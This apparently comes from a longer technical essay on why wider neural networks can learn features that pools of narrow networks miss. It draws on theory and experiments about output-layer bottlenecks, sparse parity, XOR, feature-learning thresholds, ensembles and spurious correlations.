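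A small width D restricts combinations of token probabilities more than single predictions. Suppose D = 2 and the token vectors are spaced evenly around a circle. If the final hidden vector h points along one token's vector, that token gets the highest score, and making h longer brings its probability as close to 1 as desired. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. But in the circle example, the next most likely tokens are always that token's neighbours, and the model can't choose their probabilities freely.

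Godey and colleagues tested when the limit matters in practice by freezing several language models and training new output layers of restricted rank. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also found that Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, the largest of which has a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, got worse late in training. In the smaller models, a few directions came to dominate the output layer at about the same time. The timing is consistent with a bottleneck but doesn't prove that the bottleneck caused the decline.

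The frozen models had also been trained with a full-rank output layer, and a model trained with a low-rank one might adapt to it. Godey and Artzi therefore trained eight models from the start. All had six layers of width 4,096, but the output layer's rank ranged from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model needed 700 million tokens to match the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. This experiment isolates the effect of output width better than any comparison within a model family, because everything before the output layer stays the same size.

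Godey and Artzi blame training more than capacity. The error signal has one number per token in the vocabulary, and it has to pass back through the output layer into the D numbers of the hidden state. They found that this step removes 95–99% of its size. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects in a small model with width 96 and 2.3 million parameters. Halving the rank of only the returning signal raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the output layer raised it by 0.18. A low-rank output layer evidently does harm beyond weakening the returning signal, though the proportions may differ at full scale. Murugan also points out that the part of the signal that doesn't reach the hidden state still trains the output layer.

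Pooling narrow models removes much of this limit. If an output layer takes the concatenated hidden states of four narrow models, each of width D, it has 4D inputs and the maximum rank is four times as high. The bottleneck does limit the capacity of a single narrow model, but it is no reason to expect a wide model to have features that a pool of narrow models lacks.

### Less overlap in wider models

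In the account that *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* gives, a wider model can improve without gaining any features. Suppose a model stores ν features as directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with ν much larger than m. Some overlap is unavoidable, and the largest squared overlap between two directions is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)) ≈ 1/m

With 50,000 features, this minimum is about 0.0019 at width 512 and 0.0002 at width 4,096. The squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so this part of the loss should fall in inverse proportion to the width.

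The loss of a model that dropped its rarest features would depend on how often those features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(a−1), where m is the model's width. At a = 1.2, doubling the width would cut this part of the loss by 13%, compared with 50% if the loss came from interference.

To test the prediction, the paper treats tokens as features and examines the output layers of four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The loss, minus a constant for the part that doesn't depend on model size, fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of ±0.04 on the exponent. Published results for the Chinchilla family imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. For token frequencies in text,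 a is close to 1, so a model that dropped rare tokens should improve much more slowly than these models did.

The fit is good but doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the wider models were also deeper. The paper assumes that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. When Vyas and colleagues changed only the width, the exponent on Wikitext-103 was far from 1. The test also covers only token vectors at the output, and features inside the model may not follow the same pattern.

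If narrow models do worse mainly because of interference between features, combining several of them should work well. Suppose four narrow models store the same features in independent random directions. If their activations are concatenated, the features overlap about as much as in one model four times as wide. Averaging the models' outputs could still leave a shared error, because ReLU removes only negative interference and the remaining errors can be biased in the same direction in every model.

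## Toy tasks in which width decides what is learned

Duzgun and colleagues built a synthetic task in which pooling fails, because narrow networks lose some of the signals they need.

### A label made from a sum and a product

Each input consists of seven patches in random order, and each patch is a list of 17 numbers. Five patches carry signals. Signal patch j contains sⱼvⱼ, where v₁ to v₅ are fixed directions at right angles to one another and each sign sⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The other two patches contain random noise at right angles to all five signals. The label is

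y = sign(s₁ + s₂ + s₃s₄s₅)

The product s₃s₄s₅ is also +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the label is a majority vote among s₁, s₂ and the product. The best possible accuracy depends on which signs a network can read:

| Signs known | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| s₁ | 75% |
| s₁, s₂ | 75% |
| s₃, s₄ | 50% |
| s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | 75% |
| s₃, s₄, s₅ | 75% |
| All five | 100% |

Half the time, s₁ and s₂ agree and settle the vote. Otherwise the product decides, and a network that can't compute it is right only half the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Using s₁ alone gives the same accuracy, but adding s₂ lowers the training loss from 0.56 to 0.35, because the network can then assign high probability to its answer only when s₁ and s₂ agree.

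Knowing s₃ and s₄ does not help predict the product without s₅, because s₅ reverses its sign half the time. A network can therefore benefit from learning v₁ and v₂ one at a time, but it has to learn v₃, v₄ and v₅ together.

### Why silent neurons stay silent

Duzgun and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers. In their analysis, a first-layer neuron with weights w responds to a patch x with

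max(0, w · x − 1)

Subtracting 1 sets a threshold. A signal can appear as v or −v, so a neuron responds to one of the two if w · v is above 1 or below −1. The initial weights are small enough that few neurons respond to any given signal at first.

Training changes a neuron's weights in two ways. Weight decay shrinks them towards zero, and the gradient adds multiples of only the patches the neuron responds to. If a neuron doesn't respond to v₃, those patches are all at right angles to v₃, so adding them leaves w · v₃ unchanged. Weight decay shrinks w · v₃ towards zero, so the neuron never starts responding to v₃.

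A neuron that responds to v₁ gets a steady gradient signal because reading s₁ lowers the loss, but one that responds to v₃ gets a useful signal only if its network also reads s₄ and s₅. Otherwise, weight decay can pull it below the threshold permanently.

All the pools in the experiment had 30,000 first-layer neurons in total:

| First-layer width | Networks in pool | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
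| 100 | 300 | 74.1% |
| 250 | 120 | 74.2% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 100% |
| 15,000 | 2 | 100% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 100% |

The two narrow pools did about as well as is possible using only s₁ and s₂. Duzgun and colleagues also counted responsive neurons during training. In the narrow networks, the number responding to v₃ fell to zero, while some neurons kept responding to v₁. The wide networks kept neurons for each of the five signals.

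The narrow networks reached only 75% on their training data too, so they underfit, as the narrowest CIFAR-10 classifiers did. Duzgun and colleagues present these experiments as an illustration and leave a proof to future work.

### Why the pool cannot make up the product

A feature from a network that can't read s₅ is uncorrelated with s₃s₄s₅, because the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the feature's value. The same is true of features from networks that can't read s₃ or s₄, and therefore of any weighted sum of all these features. A regression on the pooled features would explain none of the variance in the product, however many networks were included.

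Two one-neuron headlight programs could together supply their missing feature, but here at least one network has to read s₃, s₄ and s₅ by itself. One such network would be enough, because the readout could add that network's product to s₁ and s₂ from other networks.

How many networks in a pool start with neurons for all three signals? A rough estimate, which is not in the paper, treats every neuron as an independent draw. Let p be the chance that a neuron starts out responsive to a given signal. A network of width n has at least one such neuron with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If N neurons are split into N/n networks and the task requires k signals together, the expected number of complete networks is

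(N/n) · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵏ

The paper gives the initial weights a standard deviation of d^(−5/12), where d is the number of values in a patch. At d = 17 this is about 0.31, so w · v has to be almost 3.3 standard deviations from zero. Counting both signs, p is about 0.0011. With N = 30,000 and k = 3:

| Width | Networks in pool | Start with a neuron for v₃ | Start with neurons for v₃, v₄ and v₅ | Still complete if half of these neurons go silent |
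|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 32 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 250 | 120 | 30 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At width 100, unlucky initialization could explain the failure, because a pool would probably contain no network that started with all three signals. At width 250, the chance of having no such network is only about 16%. At least one of those 120 networks therefore probably started with all three signals and lost them, so silencing during training probably contributed to the failure.

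A small change could silence a responsive neuron, because at this variance it starts on average only about 8% above the threshold. About two-thirds of the complete networks at width 250 would have only one neuron for each of the three signals, and if one of those neurons went silent, the other two would no longer help. A network of width 10,000 starts with about 11 neurons per signal, so it could lose several and still have some for each signal.

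The value of p is uncertain because the same appendix gives a length for the weight vectors that doesn't match the stated standard deviation. Using that length instead would lower p to about 0.00006. Networks of width 10,000 would then start with fewer than one neuron per signal on average and should usually fail, but they all succeeded, so the larger value of p fits the results better.

It is also unclear whether the reported accuracies are for whole pools or averaged over their members. By this estimate, only a fifth of the networks of width 100 start with a neuron for v₁ or v₂, so 74% is plausible for the pool but not for a typical member. If 74% is the members' average, p must be much higher than 0.0011. Most narrow networks would then have started with all three signals, and silencing would have to explain both failures.

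Duzgun and colleagues did not test any width between 250 and 10,000. The estimate suggests that 30 networks of width 1,000 might well solve the task when pooled, even though many would fail individually.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. Without it, nearly every neuron would respond to either v or −v for every signal, and even a narrow network would start with all five. Ordinary image classifiers don't subtract a fixed 1 in their first layer, so the task shows that width can have this effect but doesn't show that width explains the gap on CIFAR-10. Duzgun and colleagues acknowledge that the toy task also doesn't reproduce the other half of the CIFAR-10 result, in which narrow networks had features that the wide network lacked.

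### Sparse parity and independent tries

A pool can sometimes learn a label that contains a product. In sparse parity, each of D inputs is +1 or −1, the label is the product of k of them, and the network has to find which k. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to a light bulb controlled by k out of many switches. As with s₃, s₄ and s₅, knowing all but one of the relevant inputs predicts the label no better than a coin toss. But here a single neuron can find all k inputs on its own.

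In the first version analysed, each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. A neuron is lucky if its s inputs include all k relevant ones. The first gradient step moves a lucky neuron's relevant weights more than its others. For k = 2 and s = 9, the paper's formulas give a gradient of 0.137 for each of the two relevant weights and 0.020, with the opposite sign, for each of the other seven weights that start at 1. If there is enough data to measure this difference, the neuron can pick out the two relevant inputs.

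Width and data can therefore substitute for each other. The chance that a neuron is lucky is roughly (s/D)ᵏ, so the network needs about (D/s)ᵏ neurons. The number of examples needed grows as s^(k−1), because the gradients are smaller when s is large. For k = 4, halving s requires 16 times as many neurons but an eighth as many examples. The theorem applies when k is even and the starting sets are not too small. When s is smaller than k, Edelman and colleagues prove that one gradient step can produce a good subnetwork, but not that the full network learns the task.

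A lucky neuron doesn't compute the product by itself. It finds the relevant inputs, and the proof for small s combines about k + 1 such neurons with different biases. For k = 2, two are enough:

x₁x₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

This is a weighted sum, so the two neurons could come from different networks. A pool of narrow networks should do about as well as one wide network with the same total number of neurons, if lucky neurons survive training in the narrow networks. Edelman and colleagues did not test pools, but they describe a wide network as an implicit ensemble of its neurons.

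Their experiments, about 200,000 training runs, fit this account. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 neurons, 50 times at each setting, and counted a run as successful if its test error was at most 10%. The success rate rose with width, apart from differences small enough to be chance, and at some dataset sizes it went from 0% to 100%. At a fixed width, more data sometimes lowered the success rate, and they don't explain why.

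They also pruned a network of 100 neurons that had learned the product of five of its 50 inputs. They kept the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their starting weights and retrained them alone. This small network learned quickly, while most five-neuron networks with new random weights did not. Like other lottery tickets, it had enough capacity but needed favorable starting weights. In another toy model, *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) found that such pruned networks came close to perfect accuracy once the original hidden layer had 128 to 256 neurons.

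Edelman and colleagues also proved a lower bound for training with noisy gradients. Some parities have no effect on training unless the numbers of parameters, training steps, examples and attempts are together large enough relative to the number of possible sets of k inputs. For 50 inputs and k = 3, there are 19,600 such sets. Training a wide network tests many starting neurons in one run, while training many narrow networks spreads the same search over several runs.

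More recent theory measures this search by how varied the neurons are, not by how many there are. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, define effective width as the number of independent functions needed to approximate all the neurons' activations to a given accuracy. Duplicate neurons add nothing to it. A network can represent a known parity with a width of order k, whatever the number of inputs. To discover an unknown parity from non-negative starting weights, in their model, the effective width times the number of fresh examples has to reach about

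D^(k−1)

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. With 100 inputs and k = 3, this is 10,000. Leaving the constants aside, an effective width of 10 would require about 1,000 examples, and an effective width of 100 would require about 100.

In their construction, splitting the neurons among separate networks could hurt learning. A neuron that starts with only k − 1 of the relevant inputs receives a strong gradient for the missing one, but not for those it already has. Different neurons can therefore identify different inputs, and the learner uses all their gradients to assemble the full set. If those neurons were in separate networks, each network might find only part of the set, with no way to combine the parts. Singh and colleagues study an idealised learner, however, and ordinary training may not assemble the set this way even in a wide network.

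### XOR, where both networks fit the data

The narrow networks in the sum-and-product task failed on both their training data and new data. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018) separate the two kinds of failure in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, using two versions of XOR.

In the plain version, the label is +1 for the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and −1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The network has one hidden layer, and half its neurons add to the output while the other half subtract from it. Four neurons are enough to represent the labels, one for each point, but Brutzkus and Globerson proved that training with four fails at least 75% of the time, while training with more than 32 almost always succeeds.

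The 75% comes from the random start. The two adding neurons have to cover (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie in opposite directions. Each neuron is equally likely to start on either side, so half the time both start on the same side and leave a point uncovered. The same is true of the two subtracting neurons. All four points are therefore covered only a quarter of the time, and training doesn't move a neuron to an uncovered point.

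When one narrow network misses a point, another may cover it. Each of the four points is uncovered in a quarter of the networks, so the chance that ten networks all miss a given point is about one in a million. A weighted sum of the four detectors is enough to compute the label, so a pool of narrow networks should succeed.

*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) studies a similar task, with four noisy clusters instead of four points. Four neurons are again enough, but a narrow network can't recover if several neurons start on the same cluster and leave another uncovered. If each neuron started on a random cluster, four neurons would cover all the clusters 9% of the time and ten neurons 78% of the time.

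Brutzkus and Globerson's second version has many pairs of numbers in each input. The label is +1 if at least one pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and −1 otherwise. The network passes the same filters over every pair and keeps each filter's largest response. Four filters are enough. Two of them each respond with 6 to one of the positive patterns, and the other two each subtract 2 for one of the negative patterns. A positive pattern contributes at least 6, which outweighs the negative patterns because together they subtract at most 4.

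They trained networks on 12 examples. Each of the six positive examples contained all four patterns, and each of the six negative examples contained both negative patterns. A network could fit this set by detecting only one positive and one negative pattern. In the run they illustrate, a network with four filters and a network with 200 filters both reached zero training error. The smaller network detected only one pattern of each kind and made errors on other inputs, while the larger one learned the rule exactly.

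For training sets of this kind, Brutzkus and Globerson proved that networks with at least 240 filters learn the full rule with probability above 99%. Networks with four filters fit the data but miss part of the rule with probability at least about 69%. When this happens, they misclassify every input that contains one particular combination of patterns.

The theorem also implies a difference in how much data the two networks need. Suppose 98% of positive examples contain all four patterns and 98% of negative examples contain both negative ones. To have a 95% chance of keeping the test error below 0.5%, the wide network needs at most 2 examples and the four-filter network at least 129. The four-filter network needs more because a training set rarely includes the unusual examples that would expose a missing detector. If 92% of the examples are this varied, the four-filter network's minimum falls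 to 17 (for slightly looser targets), and at 70% or less the theorem doesn't guarantee any difference.

In an experiment with more varied training sets, 62 of 100 networks with four filters reached zero training error, as did all 100 networks with 20 filters. Among the networks that reached zero training error, test error fell as the number of filters grew. So wider networks can generalize better even when narrow networks also fit their training data.

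Here too, other seeds would produce the missing detectors. The correct rule is a weighted sum of the filters' responses, so a pool should contain the detectors needed to compute it. If the pool's readout were trained on the same 12 examples, it could still give some detectors almost no weight, since one detector of each kind is enough to fit those examples. A penalty on large weights would discourage this by spreading the weight over all the detectors with matching responses.

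Brutzkus and Globerson also tested the idea on MNIST. They trained a network with 120 filters, grouped the filters into four clusters, and used the cluster centres as the filters of a smaller network. They then trained only the smaller network's readout and filter biases. It nearly matched the large network and did better than a four-filter network trained in the usual way. Four filters could therefore capture most of what the task needed, but ordinary training of the small network did not find them. The paper doesn't report clustering the filters of 30 separately trained four-filter networks, which would have tested whether many small networks together also find them.

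### When a pool should be enough

If each network is narrow enough that np is well below 1, the estimate for the sum-and-product task simplifies to about

N · pᵏ · n^(k−1)

Here k is the number of rare parts that have to occur in the same network. If k is 1, only the total number of neurons N matters, not the width n. This is the case for neurons that each find all the relevant inputs of a parity, and for XOR detectors. If k is 3, halving the width of every network while keeping N fixed leaves a quarter as many complete networks.

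A pool of narrow networks should therefore work when each part can be learned on its own and the readout only has to add the parts up. It is likely to fail when a part is useful only alongside others in the same network, or when later layers have to combine the parts in a way that a sum can't. The sum-and-product task has both obstacles. Joining the first layers of the trained narrow networks and training new upper layers on top would remove only the second, because the neurons for v₃ are already inactive.

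The outcome could change if learning part of the rule also reduced the network's error. Edelman and colleagues cite work by Abbe and colleagues suggesting that the time needed to learn a rule of this kind depends on the largest number of inputs the network has to add at once. If the label also depended on s₃ alone and on s₃s₄, the neuron for v₃ would be useful to a narrow network even before it could read s₅, so silencing should be less common. A network that started with no neuron for s₅ would still never learn the product.

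Even on a task with several interdependent parts, a pool of networks fails only if its members are very narrow. At p = 0.0011, about 90% of networks with 3,000 first-layer neurons would start with all three signals, and ten networks of that size would together have 30,000 such neurons, as many as the widest network.

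## Models in which extra width adds little or does harm

Width helps on the sum-and-product task because a network needs many neurons to keep all the signals it has to combine. In other models that theorists have solved, extra neurons help little or not at all, and in some experiments wider networks did worse on unusual images.

### Too little data to reveal a feature

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, study a teacher network that generates the labels a student network learns from:

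y = v₁σ(w₁ · x) + … + v_kσ(w_k · x) + noise

The input x is a list of d random numbers, and each direction wᵢ defines a feature. The strengths vᵢ decrease from v₁ to v_k, their squares add up to 1, and the noise has variance Δ.

The teacher's width k grows in proportion to d. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, explain this choice. A handful of neurons can express too little, while networks far wider than this act as kernel methods under the standard scaling. They give an example with 150 inputs in which, with enough data, an optimally trained network of 75 neurons outperforms 33,750 random neurons with a trained readout. (They started the small network near the right weights, so ordinary training might not do as well.)

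To learn feature i, a student has to estimate the d numbers in wᵢ from n examples. Whatever the student still has wrong about the other features acts as extra noise. Nguyen and Barbier find that a feature is learnable only if

(n/d) · vᵢ² / (Δ + ε) > λ

Here ε is the lowest average squared error that any student can reach on new inputs, and λ depends on the activation function σ. Below the threshold, no method can recover the feature from those examples, however wide the student is.

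For the activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, λ is the smallest value of (−q − ln(1 − q))/q³ for q between 0 and 1, where q is the overlap between the true direction and the student's estimate. The minimum is about 1.46, at q ≈ 0.65, so a feature's overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65 when the feature crosses the threshold.

The effective width k_c is the number of learnable features. Each of them adds an error of order d/n, because its direction is still slightly wrong, and each of the others adds an error of order vᵢ². As an example, take this activation with k = 100, d = 200 and vᵢ proportional to 1/i, and let the noise have the same variance as the teacher's output (Δ = 1). Solving the equations gives:

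| Training examples | Learnable features (k_c) | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 8 | 0.111 |
| 160,000 | 17 | 0.051 |
| 640,000 | 36 | 0.022 |

If vᵢ is proportional to 1/i^β with β above 1/2, the number of learnable features, k_c, grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)) until it reaches k. In this example, four times as much data makes about twice as many features learnable, and k_c reaches k at about 4.8 million training examples.

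With 160,000 examples, 17 features are learnable. A student with eight neurons can learn only about eight of them, so extra width lets it learn more. When the student's width k_s is well below k_c, the error falls as k_s^(1−2β), so doubling the width halves the error at β = 1. A student with 100 neurons still can't learn more than 17 features, and its spare neurons can fit noise.

Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam, a standard training method, on a similar teacher with less noise. Test error fell as width increased, then rose beyond a critical width. With 40,000 examples, a narrower student did better than one with the teacher's full width of 100. Students with widths near the predicted k_c improved with more data at about the predicted rate, except that with the most data, the weakest 5% or so of the features remained unlearned.

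The harm comes from how the students were trained, since the optimal student in the theory also has the teacher's full width. That optimal student averages over all the weights consistent with the data, so directions it can't determine mostly cancel out, whereas Adam finds a single set of weights. Better regularisation might therefore remove some of the harm, as it did when Kim and colleagues raised weight decay in overfitted language models.

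A pool would not help much with either problem. No network trained on the same examples can learn features below the threshold. The error formula assumes that students narrower than k_c learn the strongest features. If they do so with every seed, they all miss the same weak ones, which would produce the kind of shared bias that Vyas and colleagues measured.

With two hidden layers, the theory predicts that no student can learn anything until n is of order k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the teacher's first layer. At that point, the first layer and the strongest features of the second become learnable together.

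The derivation is not a proof. Nguyen and Barbier checked the optimal student numerically, but they started it with the first k_c features already correct, so the checks confirm the predicted errors but not k_c itself. The sudden jumps require an activation function with no quadratic part. ReLU has a quadratic part, and the single-feature version of the model has no threshold with ReLU. Nguyen and Barbier still expect the growth rates to hold more widely.

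### A target that depends on one direction

Extra neurons can also be redundant because one is enough. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, study the target

y = (w* · x)² + noise

and a network that averages the squares of p neurons. Any one neuron could represent the target by pointing along w*, so the only difficulty is finding that direction among d dimensions.

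A random neuron starts almost at right angles to w*, with an overlap of about 1/√d. The average push towards w* is proportional to the overlap, so the overlap grows exponentially from a tiny start, which takes a time proportional to ln d. Each training step uses one new example. At the best learning rate, the number of examples needed to reduce the avoidable error by a fraction T is about

n ≈ (d/2) · (1 + 1/p + 4/p² + Δ/2) · ln[(p + 1)(Td + 1 − T)/(2p)]

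With 1,000 inputs, no noise and T = 0.1, one neuron needs about 13,800 examples, ten neurons need 2,300 and an infinitely wide network needs 2,000. Ten neurons provide nearly all the benefit of width. At every width, the number of examples grows as d ln d, where d is the number of inputs, so widening the network reduces that number only by a constant factor. The reduction occurs because the terms 1/p and 4/p², which reflect the randomness of learning from one example at a time, shrink as the number of neurons, p, increases.

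Here no neuron starts much closer to w* than the rest, so width can replace much less data than it could in the sparse parity experiments of Edelman and colleagues. In those experiments, a few neurons happened to start with all the relevant inputs.

A wide network doesn't gain a new feature here, because every neuron that succeeds ends up near w* or −w*, and both give the same square. A pool of one-neuron networks would contain many copies of the same feature.

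Arnaboldi and colleagues derived the formula with fixed readout weights, but training the readout hardly changed the escape time in their simulations. The formula also assumes one pass through the data, and this assumption may matter more. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, studied two large training steps in networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs. The second step could find directions that affect the target only through a square or a higher power if it reused the first step's examples, but not if it used fresh ones.

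The step sizes also determined how many directions the network learned. If the two steps have sizes N^α₁ and N^α₂, the network learns α₂/(½ − α₁) directions in the second step, rounded down, which gives one direction if both exponents are 0.3 and four if both are 0.4. Two networks of the same width can therefore learn different numbers of features only because their learning rates differ.

### Features that are each enough on their own

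In the multi-view account of image classification, a network that learns to recognise cars by one view, such as their wheels, may neglect the others. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) formalises this account in theorems about a two-layer convolutional network. The network fits all its training data but misclassifies a fraction of about 0.5μ of new images, where μ depends on the data. Averaging the outputs of several networks trained from different random seeds reduces this error to at most 0.01μ.

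A simplified example gives similar numbers. Suppose each class has two views and a fraction μ of photographs show only one of them. A network that has learned one view at random misclassifies half of these photographs, for an error of 0.5μ. If an ensemble of L networks is right whenever any member has learned the visible view, its error is μ/2^L, so seven networks bring it below 0.01μ.

A single network of the same size as one member can also reach an error of 0.01μ if it is trained to copy the ensemble's outputs. A network of this size can therefore represent the missing views, but ordinary training doesn't find them. A network trained to copy just one other network has an error of at most 0.26μ. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that it combines the views it would learn by itself with those of its teacher. In the simplified example, two networks together have an error of 0.25μ.

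Splitting the neurons among many networks can help here because each view is useful alone, whereas in the sum-and-product task it separates signals that are useful only together. Once a network has learned one view, little error remains to drive further learning, however many neurons it has, but networks with other seeds may learn different views.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding up the outputs of ten networks and training the sum as one model. The accuracies on CIFAR-100 were:

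| Design | One network | Ten trained separately and averaged | Ten trained as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% |
| Kernel version of a small ResNet | 31.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% |

The kernel version keeps its random features fixed, so no part can leave out features that another part has made unnecessary. Joint training then does better than averaging, but for networks that learn features, it did even worse than a single network. Zhang and Bottou's jointly trained ResNet-50s fell short in a similar way.

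Ten networks joined only at the output differ from one wide network, whose neurons are connected in every layer. The same experiments include ResNet-28-10, which is five times as wide as ResNet-28-2 and has about 25 times as many parameters. One ResNet-28-10 reached 81.5% accuracy, slightly more than the ensemble of ten ResNet-28-2s. Ordinary widening could therefore replace the ensemble on this test, though it took about two and a half times as many parameters. But averaging ten ResNet-28-10s raised accuracy to 84.7%, so a single wide network had not learned everything that networks trained from other seeds could contribute.

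Some of that gain may come from averaging away random errors instead of adding views. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's arguments against this is that accuracy hardly varies between seeds, but that is weak evidence, since two networks can be equally accurate and make mistakes on different images. Their experiments on synthetic data are more convincing. When they used data without multiple views, accuracy varied more between seeds, yet averaging did not seem to help.

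Averaging ten ResNet-34s that had each learned to copy the ensemble added about 2 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 5 for ordinary ResNet-34s. The smaller gain fits the idea that each copy had already learned most of the views, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation, because copying also makes networks' mistakes more alike.

### When a wide network prefers the wrong feature

When one feature is reliable and another works only for most of the training images, a network may rely on either. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two such cases in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, but few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Gender and background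 are spurious features because they predict the label without being part of what it means.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNets of widths 1 to 96 on CelebA images. They divided the images into four groups by label and spurious feature, and gave each group equal weight in training. Average error fell as width increased, but the error in the group with the highest error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training images.

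"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" reports an experiment on Waterbirds in which images passed through a fixed ResNet-18 and then a layer of random neurons, and only the readout was trained. With 90 random neurons, the worst-group error was 26.6%. With enough neurons to fit every training image, it was at least 42.4%.

Extra width does not always do this kind of harm. Without the equal weighting, the worst-group error was high at every model size. The equal weighting forced small models to use features that worked in every group, but large models could memorise the rare images instead.

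The effect also appeared with synthetic data. Each input had 100 core numbers, equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with variance 100, and 100 spurious numbers, equal to a second attribute plus noise with variance 1. The attribute matched the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training a large model tends to produce the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. The average of the core numbers has the right sign 84% of the time, which leaves about 480 examples to memorise. The average of the spurious numbers reveals the attribute almost perfectly, which leaves only the 300 examples where the attribute doesn't match the label. A model that can memorise those 300 examples therefore has less to memorise if it relies on the spurious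 numbers.

If the attribute matched the label only half the time, the spurious rule would leave 1,500 exceptions and the core rule would still leave about 480. In the simulations, large models did better than small ones in that case, and also when the researchers replaced the spurious signal with noise.

In the Waterbirds and synthetic experiments, the wide models had the core feature, but training gave it too little weight. Their hidden neurons were random and fixed, so the readout had access to everything it would have had in a narrower model and could have given the extra neurons no weight. Sagawa and colleagues largely solved the problem by discarding most of the examples from the common groups. A large model trained on what remained, less than 5% of the data, did about as well as a small model trained on the full dataset.

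On CelebA, every layer was trained, so the widest networks might have lost some information about hair colour. Training a new readout on images balanced between the groups would show whether that information was still there. If the new readout worked well for blond men, the widest networks would already have had the right feature.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives one reason average accuracy can hide the problem. It proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss on data like the training data. Relying on the background can therefore lower test loss as long as new photographs show the same mixture of birds and backgrounds.

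How researchers pool the narrow models also matters here. Combining the random layers of 111 Waterbirds models, each with 90 neurons, would form one layer of 9,990 neurons. A new readout trained on that layer could memorise the rare birds, as it does in a single wide model. If researchers instead averaged the 111 models' outputs, each model would keep its original readout, which was trained on too few neurons to memorise the rare birds.
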